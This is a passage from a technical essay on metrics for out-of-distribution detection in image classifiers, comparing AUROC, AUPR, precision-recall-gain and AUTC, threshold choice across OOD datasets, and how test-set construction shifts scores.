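When OOD inputs are rare, a detector with a better score can still produce a large proportion of false alarms. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the example of a detector that catches every positive and flags only 1% of negatives. With one positive per 100 negatives, half of its alarms are false. For most alarms to be real when the OOD share is low, the false-positive rate must fall to about the same level as that share.

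The last column of the table shows why a detector's AUPR on a test set doesn't carry over to deployment. This detector would have an AUPR-Out of 93% on a benchmark with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, but 44% in deployment if one input in a thousand were OOD. An operator can't calculate the second figure from the first alone, because detectors with the same AUPR at one proportion of OOD inputs can have different AUPRs at another.

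For example, suppose detector C ranks half of the OOD inputs as more suspicious than every ID input and spreads the other half evenly among the ID inputs. Detector D spreads all the OOD inputs evenly among the most suspicious fifth of the ID inputs.

| | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 75% | 90% |
| AUPR-Out at an OOD share of 50% | 82% | 83% |
| AUPR-Out at an OOD share of 1% | 52% | 5% |

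On a balanced test set, C and D have nearly the same AUPR-Out, with D slightly ahead. When OOD inputs are rare, C scores ten times as high as D. In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) show a similar reversal between two classifiers as the share of positives changes, and warn that a researcher could exploit it by choosing a share at which their own method wins.

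Anyone with the full ROC curve can do the conversion, since the formula gives the precision at every threshold for any $\pi$. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, checked this on artificial data. He took a simple classifier's curve on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives and rescaled it to a ratio of one to ten. The result agreed well with the curve measured on 500 positives and 5,000 negatives.

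*Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) recommends plotting the curve for the share of positives expected in the target population, and possibly for several shares. A fixed reference share, as proposed in *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini et al., 2019), is enough if the aim is only to compare results across datasets. Neither approach corrects for OOD inputs of a different kind from those in the test set, because such inputs change the TPR itself.

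### Is AUPR better when positives are rare?

Many papers claim that AUPR is a better metric than AUROC when one class is rare. For *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make the claim. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only works that don't make it.

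The claim is still common. Wang and colleagues, who developed the graph method TIDE, wrote in 2026 that AUROC can overstate performance when OOD inputs are rare and that AUPR suits such cases better. *VAE-Inf* (2026) says much the same about rare classes in general.

*The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) is the work most often miscited in support of AUPR. It argues that precision-recall curves are more informative when the classes are very unequal. With many negatives, a large increase in false positives barely changes the FPR, so two algorithms can look alike on a ROC plot while one has much better precision. But as McDermott and colleagues point out, this is a reason to look at the curve, and it doesn't show that the area under it is the better number for choosing between models.

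Davis and Goadrich also proved that one detector's ROC curve lies on or above another's everywhere if and only if the same is true of their precision-recall curves. This follows from the formula above, because at a given TPR a lower FPR always means higher precision, whatever the share of positives. AUROC and AUPR can therefore rank two detectors differently only if the detectors' ROC curves cross. The two rankings can then differ by a wide margin, as in an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives where one curve has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPR of 0.514, while the other has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPR of only 0.038.

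In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue for precision using two sets of 20 examples. A classifier has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% on both sets, so the ROC plot would show the same point for each. Its precision is 60% on the set with ten positives and ten negatives, but 33% on the set with five positives and fifteen negatives. Saito and Rehmsmeier conclude that ROC plots can mislead readers about how reliable a classifier's positive predictions will be.

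Saito and Rehmsmeier are right about that, but their argument assumes that the share of positives in the test set is close to the share in use. They acknowledge that this is the ideal and that the true shares are usually unknown. In OOD benchmarks, the share usually depends on how many images somebody collected. With CIFAR-10 and SUN, for example, 67% of the test images are OOD, so AUPR-Out measures performance when OOD inputs are common. The rarity of OOD inputs therefore can't justify using AUPR-Out on that test set. Hendrycks and Gimpel's remark that AUPR "adjusts for" different base rates is also misleading, because AUPR depends on the base rates of the test set and doesn't correct for them.

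#### Which mistakes each area counts

McDermott and colleagues explain the difference between the areas with a pair of formulas. Choose an OOD input at random and put the threshold at its score $t$. Let $F(t)$ be the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects there, and $G(t)$ the share of all inputs it rejects. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[F(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPR-Out} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{G(t)}\right].$$

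The second formula holds because a fraction $(1-\pi)F(t)/G(t)$ of alarms are false, and precision is one minus that fraction. Both areas average the false alarm rate over the OOD inputs, but AUPR-Out first divides it by the overall alarm rate. The overall alarm rate is small at the top of the ranking, so errors there affect AUPR-Out more than errors lower down.

In the five-input ranking, for example, moving the second OOD input from fourth place to third raises AUROC by 17 points and AUPR-Out by 8. Moving it from third to second raises both by 17 points.

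McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that correcting two neighbouring inputs in the wrong order always raises AUPR more when the pair is higher in the ranking. As stated, this has exceptions. If the $k$-th input is ID, the next is OOD, and there are $m$ OOD inputs among the first $k+1$, then swapping the pair raises average precision by

$$\frac{m}{k\,(k+1)\,n_{\text{OOD}}},$$

where $n_{\text{OOD}}$ is the number of OOD inputs. Now take a ranking of four ID inputs, four OOD inputs, one ID input and one OOD input. Correcting the upper mistake adds 1.0 points and correcting the lower one adds 1.1. The exceptions need a ranking whose precision rises a lot on the way down, which is unusual for a good detector, so the general picture survives.

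Their practical conclusion is that the choice between the two areas should depend on which errors are costly, not on how rare the positives are. The running example (detector A) and detector B, which has the same AUROC, provide a test:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 91% | 91% |
| AUPR-Out at an OOD share of 50% | 93% | 86% |
| AUPR-Out at an OOD share of 1% | 60% | 6% |
| Most OOD inputs caught with half of alarms real, at a share of 1% | 60% | impossible |
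| ID inputs rejected to catch 95% of OOD inputs | 61.4% | 24.9% |

At an OOD share of 1%, A's AUPR-Out is ten times B's, a difference that does not show up in AUROC at all. The difference is real, because the inputs A ranks as most suspicious are nearly all OOD, while fewer than 8% of B's alarms are real at any threshold. A team that can review only a handful of alarms a day should choose A. But if a missed OOD input could kill someone and the detector has to catch 95% of them, B does so with less than half as many false alarms. The OOD share is 1% in both cases, so the rarity of OOD inputs can't determine which detector is better.

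This supports McDermott and colleagues' main point, but it makes a weaker case for AUROC than they do, since AUROC doesn't distinguish A from B for the second team either. They recommend AUROC when misses are especially harmful and when nobody knows the application, because it weights every correction equally. That weighting, however, includes many thresholds that few systems could use. With OOD as positive, four fifths of the ROC plot's width belongs to thresholds that reject more than 20% of ID inputs. For this reason, Brabec and colleagues object to using AUROC on heavily imbalanced problems.

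Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, also reject the standard advice. They argue from simulations and a case study in biology that the advice rests on a misreading of the two kinds of plot, and that the ROC curve is robust to imbalance. This is true in the sense that the curve stays the same when the class proportions change. Supporters of the standard advice would reply that precision does change, and that the ROC curve alone doesn't show it. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) accepts both points, stating that AUROC favours neither class but doesn't reflect the number of errors.

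Neither AUROC nor AUPR is well suited to an application with a known limit on false alarms. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC because most detections can be false even when the FPR is small. It also rejects AUPR, which measures the best precision for a required recall, because the application needs the best recall for a required precision. The fourth row of the table above gives the best recall for a required precision.

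#### Groups with different shares of positives

McDermott and colleagues also argue that AUPR can be unfair to groups in which positives are rarer. Suppose two hospitals share a detector, and 5% of scans are OOD at the first and 1% at the second. The first hospital will usually have more OOD scans near the top of the joint ranking, where errors lower AUPR most. A developer who chooses between versions by their joint AUPR-Out will tend to pick the one that works best for the first hospital.

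They proved a limiting case, in which positives become vanishingly rare in one group and that group's scores are perfectly calibrated (equal to the true probabilities). They then simulated groups with 5% and 1% positives. At each step, the procedure tried 15 small random reorderings of the scores and kept the best one. Choosing by AUROC raised the AUROC of both groups, while choosing by AUPR lowered the AUROC of the group with 1% positives.

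The evidence from real data is weaker. On four datasets common in fairness research, the results were mixed when the groups had similar shares of positives. The tilt toward the group with more positives was clearer when the shares differed more (the rank correlation between the tilt and the difference in shares was 0.905), but it was mild throughout.

### Precision gain and recall gain

Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, accept that precision and recall are the right quantities when true negatives add no value, but object to averaging precision in the ordinary way. For example, at an OOD share of 1%, detector C's precision is 100% for the first half of the OOD inputs and mostly a few percent or less for the rest, for an average of 52%. The number of alarms per OOD input caught is one divided by the precision. At a precision of 52%, that would be about two, but catching every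 OOD input with C means rejecting every input, which raises 100 alarms per OOD input caught.

They therefore rescale both quantities. With $\pi$ as the share of positives,

$$\text{precision gain} = \frac{\text{precision}-\pi}{(1-\pi)\,\text{precision}}, \qquad \text{recall gain} = \frac{\text{recall}-\pi}{(1-\pi)\,\text{recall}}.$$

Precision gain and recall gain are each 1 when the original quantity is 1, and 0 when it equals $\pi$. A detector that rejects everything has a precision of $\pi$, so its precision gain is 0 whatever the value of $\pi$. Points on the new curve can be joined by straight lines. Flach and Kull prove that the area under this curve is related to an average of the rescaled F1 score, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

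The change affects which model ranks first. Flach and Kull compared 30 models on each of 886 classification tasks. The best model differed between AUPR and the new area in 24% of tasks, between AUPR and AUROC in 29%, and between the new area and AUROC in 22%. These results don't establish which metric is right.

The new area still depends on the OOD share because recall gain does. Williams shows that precision gain equals $1 - \text{FPR}/\text{TPR}$, which doesn't depend on the share. At a share of 1%, a recall of 2% has a recall gain of 0.505, and a recall of 10% has a gain of 0.909. Half of the horizontal axis therefore covers recalls between 1% and 2%. The correction makes the averaging sounder, but when OOD inputs are rare, the new area is of little use to anyone who needs to catch most of them.

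### Errors in computing the area

Average precision adds up rectangles, but some software joins the measured points with straight lines, which usually overstates the area under a precision-recall curve. Straight lines are legitimate on a ROC curve, because a detector can reach any point on the line between two measured points by choosing at random between their thresholds.

Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives. One threshold has 5 true and 5 false positives, and the next has 10 true and 30 false positives, so there are five more false positives for each additional true positive. At 7 true positives there are 15 false positives, and precision is $7/22$, or 32%, while a straight line between the two precision-recall points gives 40%. The error grows with the distance between points. For a curve with one measured point, at 2% recall and 100% precision, they found an area of 0.031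 with the correct interpolation and 0.50 with a straight line.

Tied scores create such distances. Suppose that detector A outputs only "accept" or "reject" at its 95% threshold, and that 1% of inputs are OOD. Its curve then has only two measured points, one at 75.1% recall and 13% precision, and the other at 100% recall and 1% precision. Average precision is 10%, and the correct interpolation gives 11%. A program that starts the curve at 0% recall and 100% precision and connects the points with straight lines returns 44%.

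Widely used software tools can compute different AUPRs from the same predictions. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, ran ten tools on one set of yes-or-no predictions of whether blood cells belonged to a certain type. The tools returned six different AUPRs, from 0.416 to 0.684, though most gave the same AUROC.

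Rankings also changed. In a contest to predict a pregnancy complication, one of 13 teams came first, tenth or last depending on the tool and its settings. The Python library scikit-learn offers both average precision and an area calculated by joining points with straight lines, so naming the library doesn't identify the method. Chen and colleagues advise authors not to join points with straight lines, and to state the tool, its version and the method.

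Even with the right formula, a finite test set limits how accurately AUPR can be estimated when OOD inputs are rare. With 1,000 ID test inputs and a fixed threshold, a measured false alarm rate of 5% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.6% to 6.4%. At an OOD share of 1%, detector A's precision of 13% could then lie between 11% and 17%, even if its recall were known exactly.

The top of the ranking is even harder to estimate. When 0.1% of inputs are OOD, half of A's alarms are correct at the threshold where it catches 43% of OOD inputs and rejects 0.043% of ID inputs. That is about four false alarms among 10,000 ID test inputs, and the count could easily be two or seven by chance.

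Brabec and colleagues advise against discarding OOD test inputs to match their share in deployment, because this throws away information about recall. With 10,000 ID inputs and a target share of 0.1%, only ten OOD inputs would remain, and the standard error of a 75% recall would be 14 percentage points. Keeping 10,000 OOD inputs reduces it to 0.4 points, and precision at the target share can still be calculated by putting that share into the formula for precision.

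## One threshold for every kind of unfamiliar input

Benchmarks usually score a detector on one OOD dataset at a time. They pair the same ID test images with house numbers, then with textures, then with plants, and average the results. A deployed system has a single threshold, which someone sets before the OOD inputs arrive and without knowing which kind will come next. Whether the average describes such a system depends on the metric, because some metrics use a different threshold for each dataset.

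### Which metrics move the threshold

Suppose that ID scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as in the running example, and that a detector meets two equally common kinds of OOD input. Both have a standard deviation of 1, but the easy kind has a mean score of −5 and the hard kind a mean of −1. The last column treats the two kinds as one pooled dataset, so any threshold has to serve both:

| Metric | Easy kind | Hard kind | Mean of the two | Both kinds pooled |
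|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95, ID-positive | 0.04% | 74.0% | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| FPR95, OOD-positive | 0.04% | 74.0% | 37.0% | 61.1% |
| Minimum detection error | 0.6% | 30.9% | 15.7% | 20.2% |
| AUROC | 99.98% | 76.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The ID-positive FPR95 uses the threshold −1.645 in every column, because the threshold depends only on the ID scores. Its mean of 37.0% is therefore the share of OOD inputs that a detector with that threshold would accept. The OOD-positive version uses a threshold of −3.36 for the easy kind and 0.64 for the hard kind. Its mean is also 37.0%, but a detector with one threshold would have to reject 61.1% of ID inputs to catch 95% of the pooled OOD inputs.

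The minimum detection error has the same problem. The best threshold is −2.5 for the easy kind and −0.5 for the hard kind, and a single threshold between them makes more mistakes than the mean of the two minimum errors. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses this metric, whose threshold changes with the OOD dataset, alongside the ID-positive FPR95, whose threshold stays fixed.

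AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, and its mean over the two datasets equals the pooled value because a random OOD input is equally likely to be of either kind. The mean AUPR generally differs from the pooled AUPR, since precision isn't proportional to the FPR. But two high AUROCs don't imply that one threshold suits both datasets. Detectors A and B, from the earlier comparison of ROC curves, have the same ID scores, so we can treat their OOD scores as one detector's scores on two kinds of input. The AUROC is 91% for each kind, but at the 95% threshold the detector accepts 24.9% of the first kind and 61.4% of the second.

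A similar problem occurs in image segmentation, where a detector marks unfamiliar objects pixel by pixel. The 2025 survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* criticizes an evaluation that picks the threshold with the best F1 score on labelled pixels and then uses it to count detected objects. Developers of real cars rarely have enough labelled OOD objects to choose the threshold this way.

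### Uneven results at a fixed threshold

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that researchers evaluate OOD detectors with little consideration for the threshold. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that two detectors, E and F, each reject 5% of ID inputs and miss these shares of three kinds of OOD image:

| Detector | Objects | Rooms | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 5% | 10% | 50% |
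| F | 15% | 5% | 5% |

Someone who tested only on objects would choose E, because it misses a third as many of those images. E would then accept half of the house numbers.

Tuning the threshold on OOD images can make a detector look better than it is. If the tuning images closely resemble the ID images, catching them requires a strict threshold, which may reject far more than 5% of ID inputs. A comparison that counts only missed OOD inputs would then favour the tuned threshold over the 5% rule, even if the tuning images were a poor choice.

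The choice of tuning data matters for the score as well. Liang and colleagues found it unimportant for ODIN, but *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that performance can vary significantly with the dataset used. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much of the benefit survives on a new kind of OOD input. They fitted each detector on half of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half, which is the usual check. Then they fitted it on the other OOD datasets in the benchmark and tested it on the same images as before. The AUROCs, averaged over 11 networks for ImageNet and six architectures for CIFAR-100, were:

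| What the researchers fitted on OOD data | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, unseen dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| Weights for 13 summary quantities | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Weights for all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

The score in the first row compares an input's distance to the nearest class mean with the variance of its distances to all the class means. The last row looks almost perfect under the usual check, but with CIFAR-100 as ID, it is six points worse on an unseen dataset than the score that used no OOD data. Lee and Kang attribute this to the fit learning to recognize a particular dataset instead of unfamiliarity in general. Testing on held-out images from the same dataset can't reveal this problem.

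They found no such loss when they chose a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation dataset. This supports ODIN-style tuning, but it doesn't show that a threshold tuned this way would transfer, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

### How far apart the scores lie

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that AUROC and AUPR don't measure how far apart ID and OOD scores are. Suppose one detector gives every ID input a score of 0.9 and every OOD input 0.1, while another gives them 0.51 and 0.50. Both have an AUROC and an AUPR of 100%, but a threshold of 0.6 separates the first detector's ID and OOD inputs perfectly and rejects every ID input for the second.

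These detectors have the same values on both metrics because the metrics depend only on how the scores rank the inputs. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves this for AUROC by showing that a strictly increasing function preserves the order and the ties in every pair of scores, so each pair still contributes the same amount.

Their alternative is the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC). It first rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, then averages the areas under two curves, the FPR and the false negative rate (FNR), each plotted against the threshold:

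$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 \text{FPR}(\tau)\, d\tau + \int_0^1 \text{FNR}(\tau)\, d\tau\right), \qquad \text{FNR} = 1 - \text{TPR}.$$

Lower is better. Take three ID inputs with scores 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and three OOD inputs with scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0:

- For thresholds between 0 and 0.1, the detector accepts two of the three OOD inputs, and between 0.1 and 0.5 it accepts one. The area under the FPR curve is $0.1 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.2$.
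- Between 0.6 and 0.8 it rejects one ID input, and between 0.8 and 1 it rejects two. The area under the FNR curve is $0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.2$.

The AUTC is therefore 0.2, even though the ranking is perfect. It would be 0 only if every ID input scored 1 and every OOD input scored 0. If the scores are unrelated to whether an input is ID or OOD, the AUTC is about 0.5.

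There is a quicker way to compute it. The detector accepts an OOD input with score $s$ at every threshold from 0 to $s$, so the area under the FPR curve is simply the mean OOD score, $\bar s_{\text{OOD}}$. By the same reasoning, the area under the FNR curve is one minus the mean ID score, and

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\bar s_{\text{ID}} - \bar s_{\text{OOD}})}{2}.$$

So AUTC measures only the difference between two means. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, had already derived the same quantity for binary classifiers in general. They proved that it is the expected loss when the threshold is drawn at random from the score range and every weighting of the two errors is equally likely. It is a version of the mean absolute error, which they describe as "rediscovered many times under different names".

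They also show that AUROC corresponds to a different way of setting the threshold, which is to choose at random what share of inputs to call positive. The way thresholds are set can determine which model is better. In their example, a naive Bayes classifier has an AUROC of 0.79 and a decision tree has 0.67. If the user sets the threshold by the share of positive calls, naive Bayes has the lower expected loss, 0.188 against 0.248. If the user sets it at a given score, the tree has the lower expected loss, 0.231 against 0.328. The usual rule for OOD detection, which accepts 95% of ID inputs, sets the threshold by a share, so it resembles AUROC more than AUTC.

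### Rescaling the scores

This causes a serious problem for AUTC. In the six-input example, we can stretch the scores without changing their order, so that 0.6, 0.8 and 1 become 0.98, 0.99 and 1, while 0, 0.1 and 0.5 become 0, 0.004 and 0.02. If the designer recomputes the quantile threshold from the stretched validation scores, it falls on the same validation input as before, and the detector accepts the same inputs. Yet the AUTC drops from 0.2 to 0.009.

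AUTC averages the mean of the two error rates over all thresholds on the scale, so it can't be lower than the smallest such mean, which is the minimum detection error. Stretching the scale steeply enough around the best threshold brings AUTC arbitrarily close to that minimum, while squeezing nearly all scores together at one end moves it toward 50%. Rescaling can therefore give the running example almost any AUTC from 14.6% to 50% without changing the detector's decisions. Stretching the scale around the 95% threshold instead brings AUTC close to an existing metric, the detection error that Liang and colleagues reported.

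Researchers can change the AUTC without trying to inflate it, through routine choices such as whether to use a probability or its logarithm as the score, or which softmax temperature to use.

The initial rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 adds another problem. To compute AUTC, the pytorch-ood library subtracts the lowest score in the combined ID and OOD test data from every score, then divides by the range. Suppose the lowest OOD score in the six-input example were −9 instead of 0. That input would be even easier to detect, but the rescaled ID scores would be 1, 0.98 and 0.96 and the OOD scores 0.95, 0.91 and 0. The AUTC would rise from 0.2 to 0.32.

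Because the range includes the OOD test scores, each OOD dataset also gets its own scale. The same threshold on the original scores can be 0.3 on one dataset's scale and 0.7 on another's, so AUTC computed this way has a form of the problem that a single threshold was supposed to expose. Scores with a fixed range, such as the maximum softmax probability, avoid this if they are not rescaled.

A large difference in means isn't a reliable sign of good detection. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested three uncertainty scores on hospital records, with intensive-care patients as ID and newborns as OOD. The score with the largest ratio of OOD mean to ID mean, 1.7, had the lowest AUROC, 77.8%. In both groups, most patients had scores near zero, with a long tail of high scores. AUTC uses the difference in means rather than the ratio, but long tails can distort either one.

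### Does a wide gap help?

The best defense of AUTC is that a wide gap between ID and OOD scores makes a misplaced threshold less harmful. In the earlier example, the easy OOD inputs have a mean score of −5. A second detector might give them a mean of −8. If the designer puts the threshold halfway between the ID and OOD means, it is −2.5 for the first detector and −4 for the second. If blur then lowers every ID score by one, the first detector rejects 6.7% of the blurred ID inputs, and the second only 0.1%. AUROC hardly reflects this real advantage, because it is practically 100% for both detectors before the blur.

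But the designer gets this advantage only by putting the threshold inside the gap. With the 95% rule, the threshold is −1.645 for both detectors, and both reject 26% of the blurred inputs. To set it lower, the designer has to trust that future OOD inputs will score as low as those in the test. The gap's width also has to be measured relative to the shifts that occur in practice, such as the drop in score caused by blur, whereas AUTC measures it relative to the range of the test scores.

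The concern behind AUTC is still justified. In their benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, Mittag and colleagues found that a detector can separate normal and anomalous scores well at each moment and still be slow to raise an alarm at a preset threshold. They conclude that a designer has to decide whether ranking, false alarms or speed matters most. This supports reporting both error rates and the delay at the threshold in use, and neither measurement requires AUTC.

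AUTC has had some uptake, and pytorch-ood includes code for it. Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025) discuss it in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, a study of arc welding. They note that AUTC deliberately leaves out whether the model classifies ID inputs correctly, and they propose a metric that also includes the accuracy of the quality predictions.

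### Average or worst case

If the threshold is fixed, the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts from any mixture is a weighted average of its shares for the individual kinds, so it cannot exceed the highest of those shares. In the invented example, detector E accepts at most 50% of any mixture of the three kinds, and F at most 15%. The equal-weight averages are 21.7% and 8.3%, but those apply only if the three kinds are equally common. If rooms and house numbers are equally common, E is the better choice only when objects make up more than about 71% of the OOD inputs.

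Unlike the mean, the highest OOD-positive FPR95 in the table also has a clear meaning. It is the share of ID inputs the detector must reject to catch at least 95% of every kind of OOD input, because doing so requires the strictest of the separate thresholds. In the example with two kinds, that share is 74.0%.

Averages and worst cases can lead to opposite choices. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists FPR95s for ten established scores on OpenOOD's tests for ImageNet, including:

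| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 74.5% | 56.9% | 43.3% | 60.9% | 50.1% | 57.1% |
| The same with a fitted temperature | 73.9% | 55.1% | 37.6% | 56.9% | 45.4% | 53.8% |
| ReAct | 77.6% | 55.8% | 16.7% | 29.6% | 32.6% | 42.5% |
| ViM | 80.4% | 62.3% | 30.7% | 10.5% | 32.8% | 43.3% |

ReAct has the lowest mean of the ten, and ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the features are, comes second. The two softmax scores come first when the scores are ranked by worst case, and ViM comes second to last. But SSB-hard is the worst dataset for all ten scores, so the worst-case ranking depends only on SSB-hard and not on the other four datasets. I would choose ReAct over a softmax score for most purposes, since it is three or four points worse on SSB-hard but more than twenty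 points better on iNaturalist and Textures.

A table can also make a detector look more dependable if it uses a different detection score for each dataset. For example, the lowest FPR95s that Rozumnyi and colleagues report for EVA02-L come from ViM on iNaturalist plants and from NAC on IN1k-OOD. This fairly shows how hard each dataset is, but a system could match those results only if it were known in advance which OOD data it would receive.

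*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared the maximum softmax probability, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets and found that none was consistently better than the others. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors were also inconsistent across ID data. It tested seven detectors that compare an image with the names of the known classes, using 17 ID datasets that ranged from pets to satellite images. Every detector had an FPR95 of at least 89% on at least one dataset. The paper recommends that papers report the worst result and that users test a detector again whenever the ID data or the network changes.

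#### How finely to divide the OOD data

The worst case depends on what counts as one kind of input. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, reports results for individual OOD classes. When the task was to recognize almonds, GRAM, the score with the best mean, had an FPR95 of 93.4% on rye flakes. Its FPR95 was 90.6% on wood pellets and 57.6% on cigarette butts, which a person would easily tell apart from almonds. An average over a dataset with many classes would hide these failures.

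Dividing the data further eventually makes the worst case useless. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) points out that if the worst case covers every single OOD input, one input with high confidence brings the AUROC close to zero. (That paper uses "worst-case AUC" for something else, the AUROC after an attacker has slightly altered each OOD input to raise its confidence.)

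Small classes also make the worst case look worse than it is. Suppose a detector's true acceptance rate is 30% for each of 20 OOD classes, and the test set has 50 images per class. Each measured rate has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so the highest of the 20 will typically be about 42% by chance. A report of the worst class should therefore include its number of images and, ideally, a second measurement on new images.

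#### Combining scores

If different scores fail on different kinds of OOD input, a detector can use several at once. De la Jara and colleagues convert three scores to percentiles among ID inputs and take the lowest, so an input counts as familiar only if all three percentiles are high enough. They again set the threshold using only ID data. This change lowered the average FPR95 of one detector, GL-MCM, from 38.1% to 28.8%.

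The drawback is that each score rejects fewer inputs. If the three scores were independent on ID inputs, each could reject only the lowest 1.7% of them for a combined rate of about 5%, since $1 - 0.983^3 \approx 0.05$. A combination can therefore do worse than a single score on the kind of OOD input that the single score detects best.

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) also combines several scores, treating each as a separate statistical test. With a DenseNet and CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the AUROCs of three single-score detectors varied by 10.5% on average across kinds of OOD input, compared with 0.5% for the combination.

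## How the choice of test data moves the scores

Every metric so far depends on both the detector and the OOD test set. Nobody can draw a random sample of everything outside the known classes, so researchers choose particular images to represent it. Choosing different images can change a method's AUROC by nearly twenty points or change which method ranks first.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD

OpenOOD v1.5 divides its OOD datasets into near-OOD, which resemble the ID data, and far-OOD, which don't. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues divided them by content. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are near because they also show particular objects, while handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes are far. ImageNet's 1,000 classes make it hard to judge what counts as near by meaning alone, so they grouped its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. SSB-hard and NINCO are near, and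 iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O are far, so the near-OOD data for ImageNet are harder by construction.

These are the AUROCs of three scores, averaged over the datasets in each group. ASH sets the smallest values in a late layer to zero before computing the logits.

| ID data and OOD group | Maximum softmax probability | ASH | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, near | 76.0% | 78.2% | 71.1% |
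| ImageNet, far | 85.2% | 95.7% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0% | 75.3% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7% | 78.5% | 93.0% |

On ImageNet, ASH beats the softmax baseline by 10.5 points on far-OOD data but by only 2.2 points on near-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because near-OOD detection is harder, and partly because earlier researchers designed and tested their methods mainly on far-OOD data.

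No method is best on every benchmark. ASH has the best AUROCs on ImageNet for a network with ordinary training, but on CIFAR-10 it scores more than 12 points below the baseline. The nearest-neighbour score does well on CIFAR-10 but falls below the baseline on near-OOD data for ImageNet. The networks differed as well as the test data, with a small ResNet-18 used for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

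Near-OOD data can be easier to detect than far-OOD data. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the softmax baseline has an AUROC of 80.3% on near-OOD data and 77.8% on far-OOD data. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* reports a larger reversal for the same ID dataset, in more recent results averaged over 100 repetitions with a vision transformer. At a TPR of 95%, the Mahalanobis score accepted 58.8% of CIFAR-10 images, which are near-OOD, and 81.0% of handwritten digits, which are far-OOD. NNGuide, which adjusts the classifier's confidence by an image's similarity to its nearest training images, had the usual order, accepting 90.1% of the CIFAR-10 images and 66.7% of the digits. "Near" and "far" describe how images look to people, and a network's features do not necessarily follow the same order.

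### Known objects in OOD test sets

ImageNet's classes include so many everyday things that it is hard to find photographs without any of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues took 400 random images from each of twelve OOD test sets and looked for objects from the 1,000 classes, leaving out unclear cases. The last column below follows from the shares they found:

| OOD test set | Images with an ID object | FPR95 of a perfect detector |
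|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54.2% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 50.7% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 36.3% |
| IN1k-OOD | 32.1% | 30.5% |
| 360 open-set classes | 26.9% | 25.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19.2% |
| Textures, four classes removed | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2.4% |

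To see where the last column comes from, let $q$ be the share of "OOD" images that are really ID. Let $a$ be the share of these that the detector accepts, and $F$ the share of truly OOD images that it accepts. The measured value is

$$\text{FPR95} = q\,a + (1-q)\,F.$$

A perfect detector has $F = 0$. If it accepts the mislabelled images as often as other ID images, then $a = 0.95$ and the result is $0.95\,q$.

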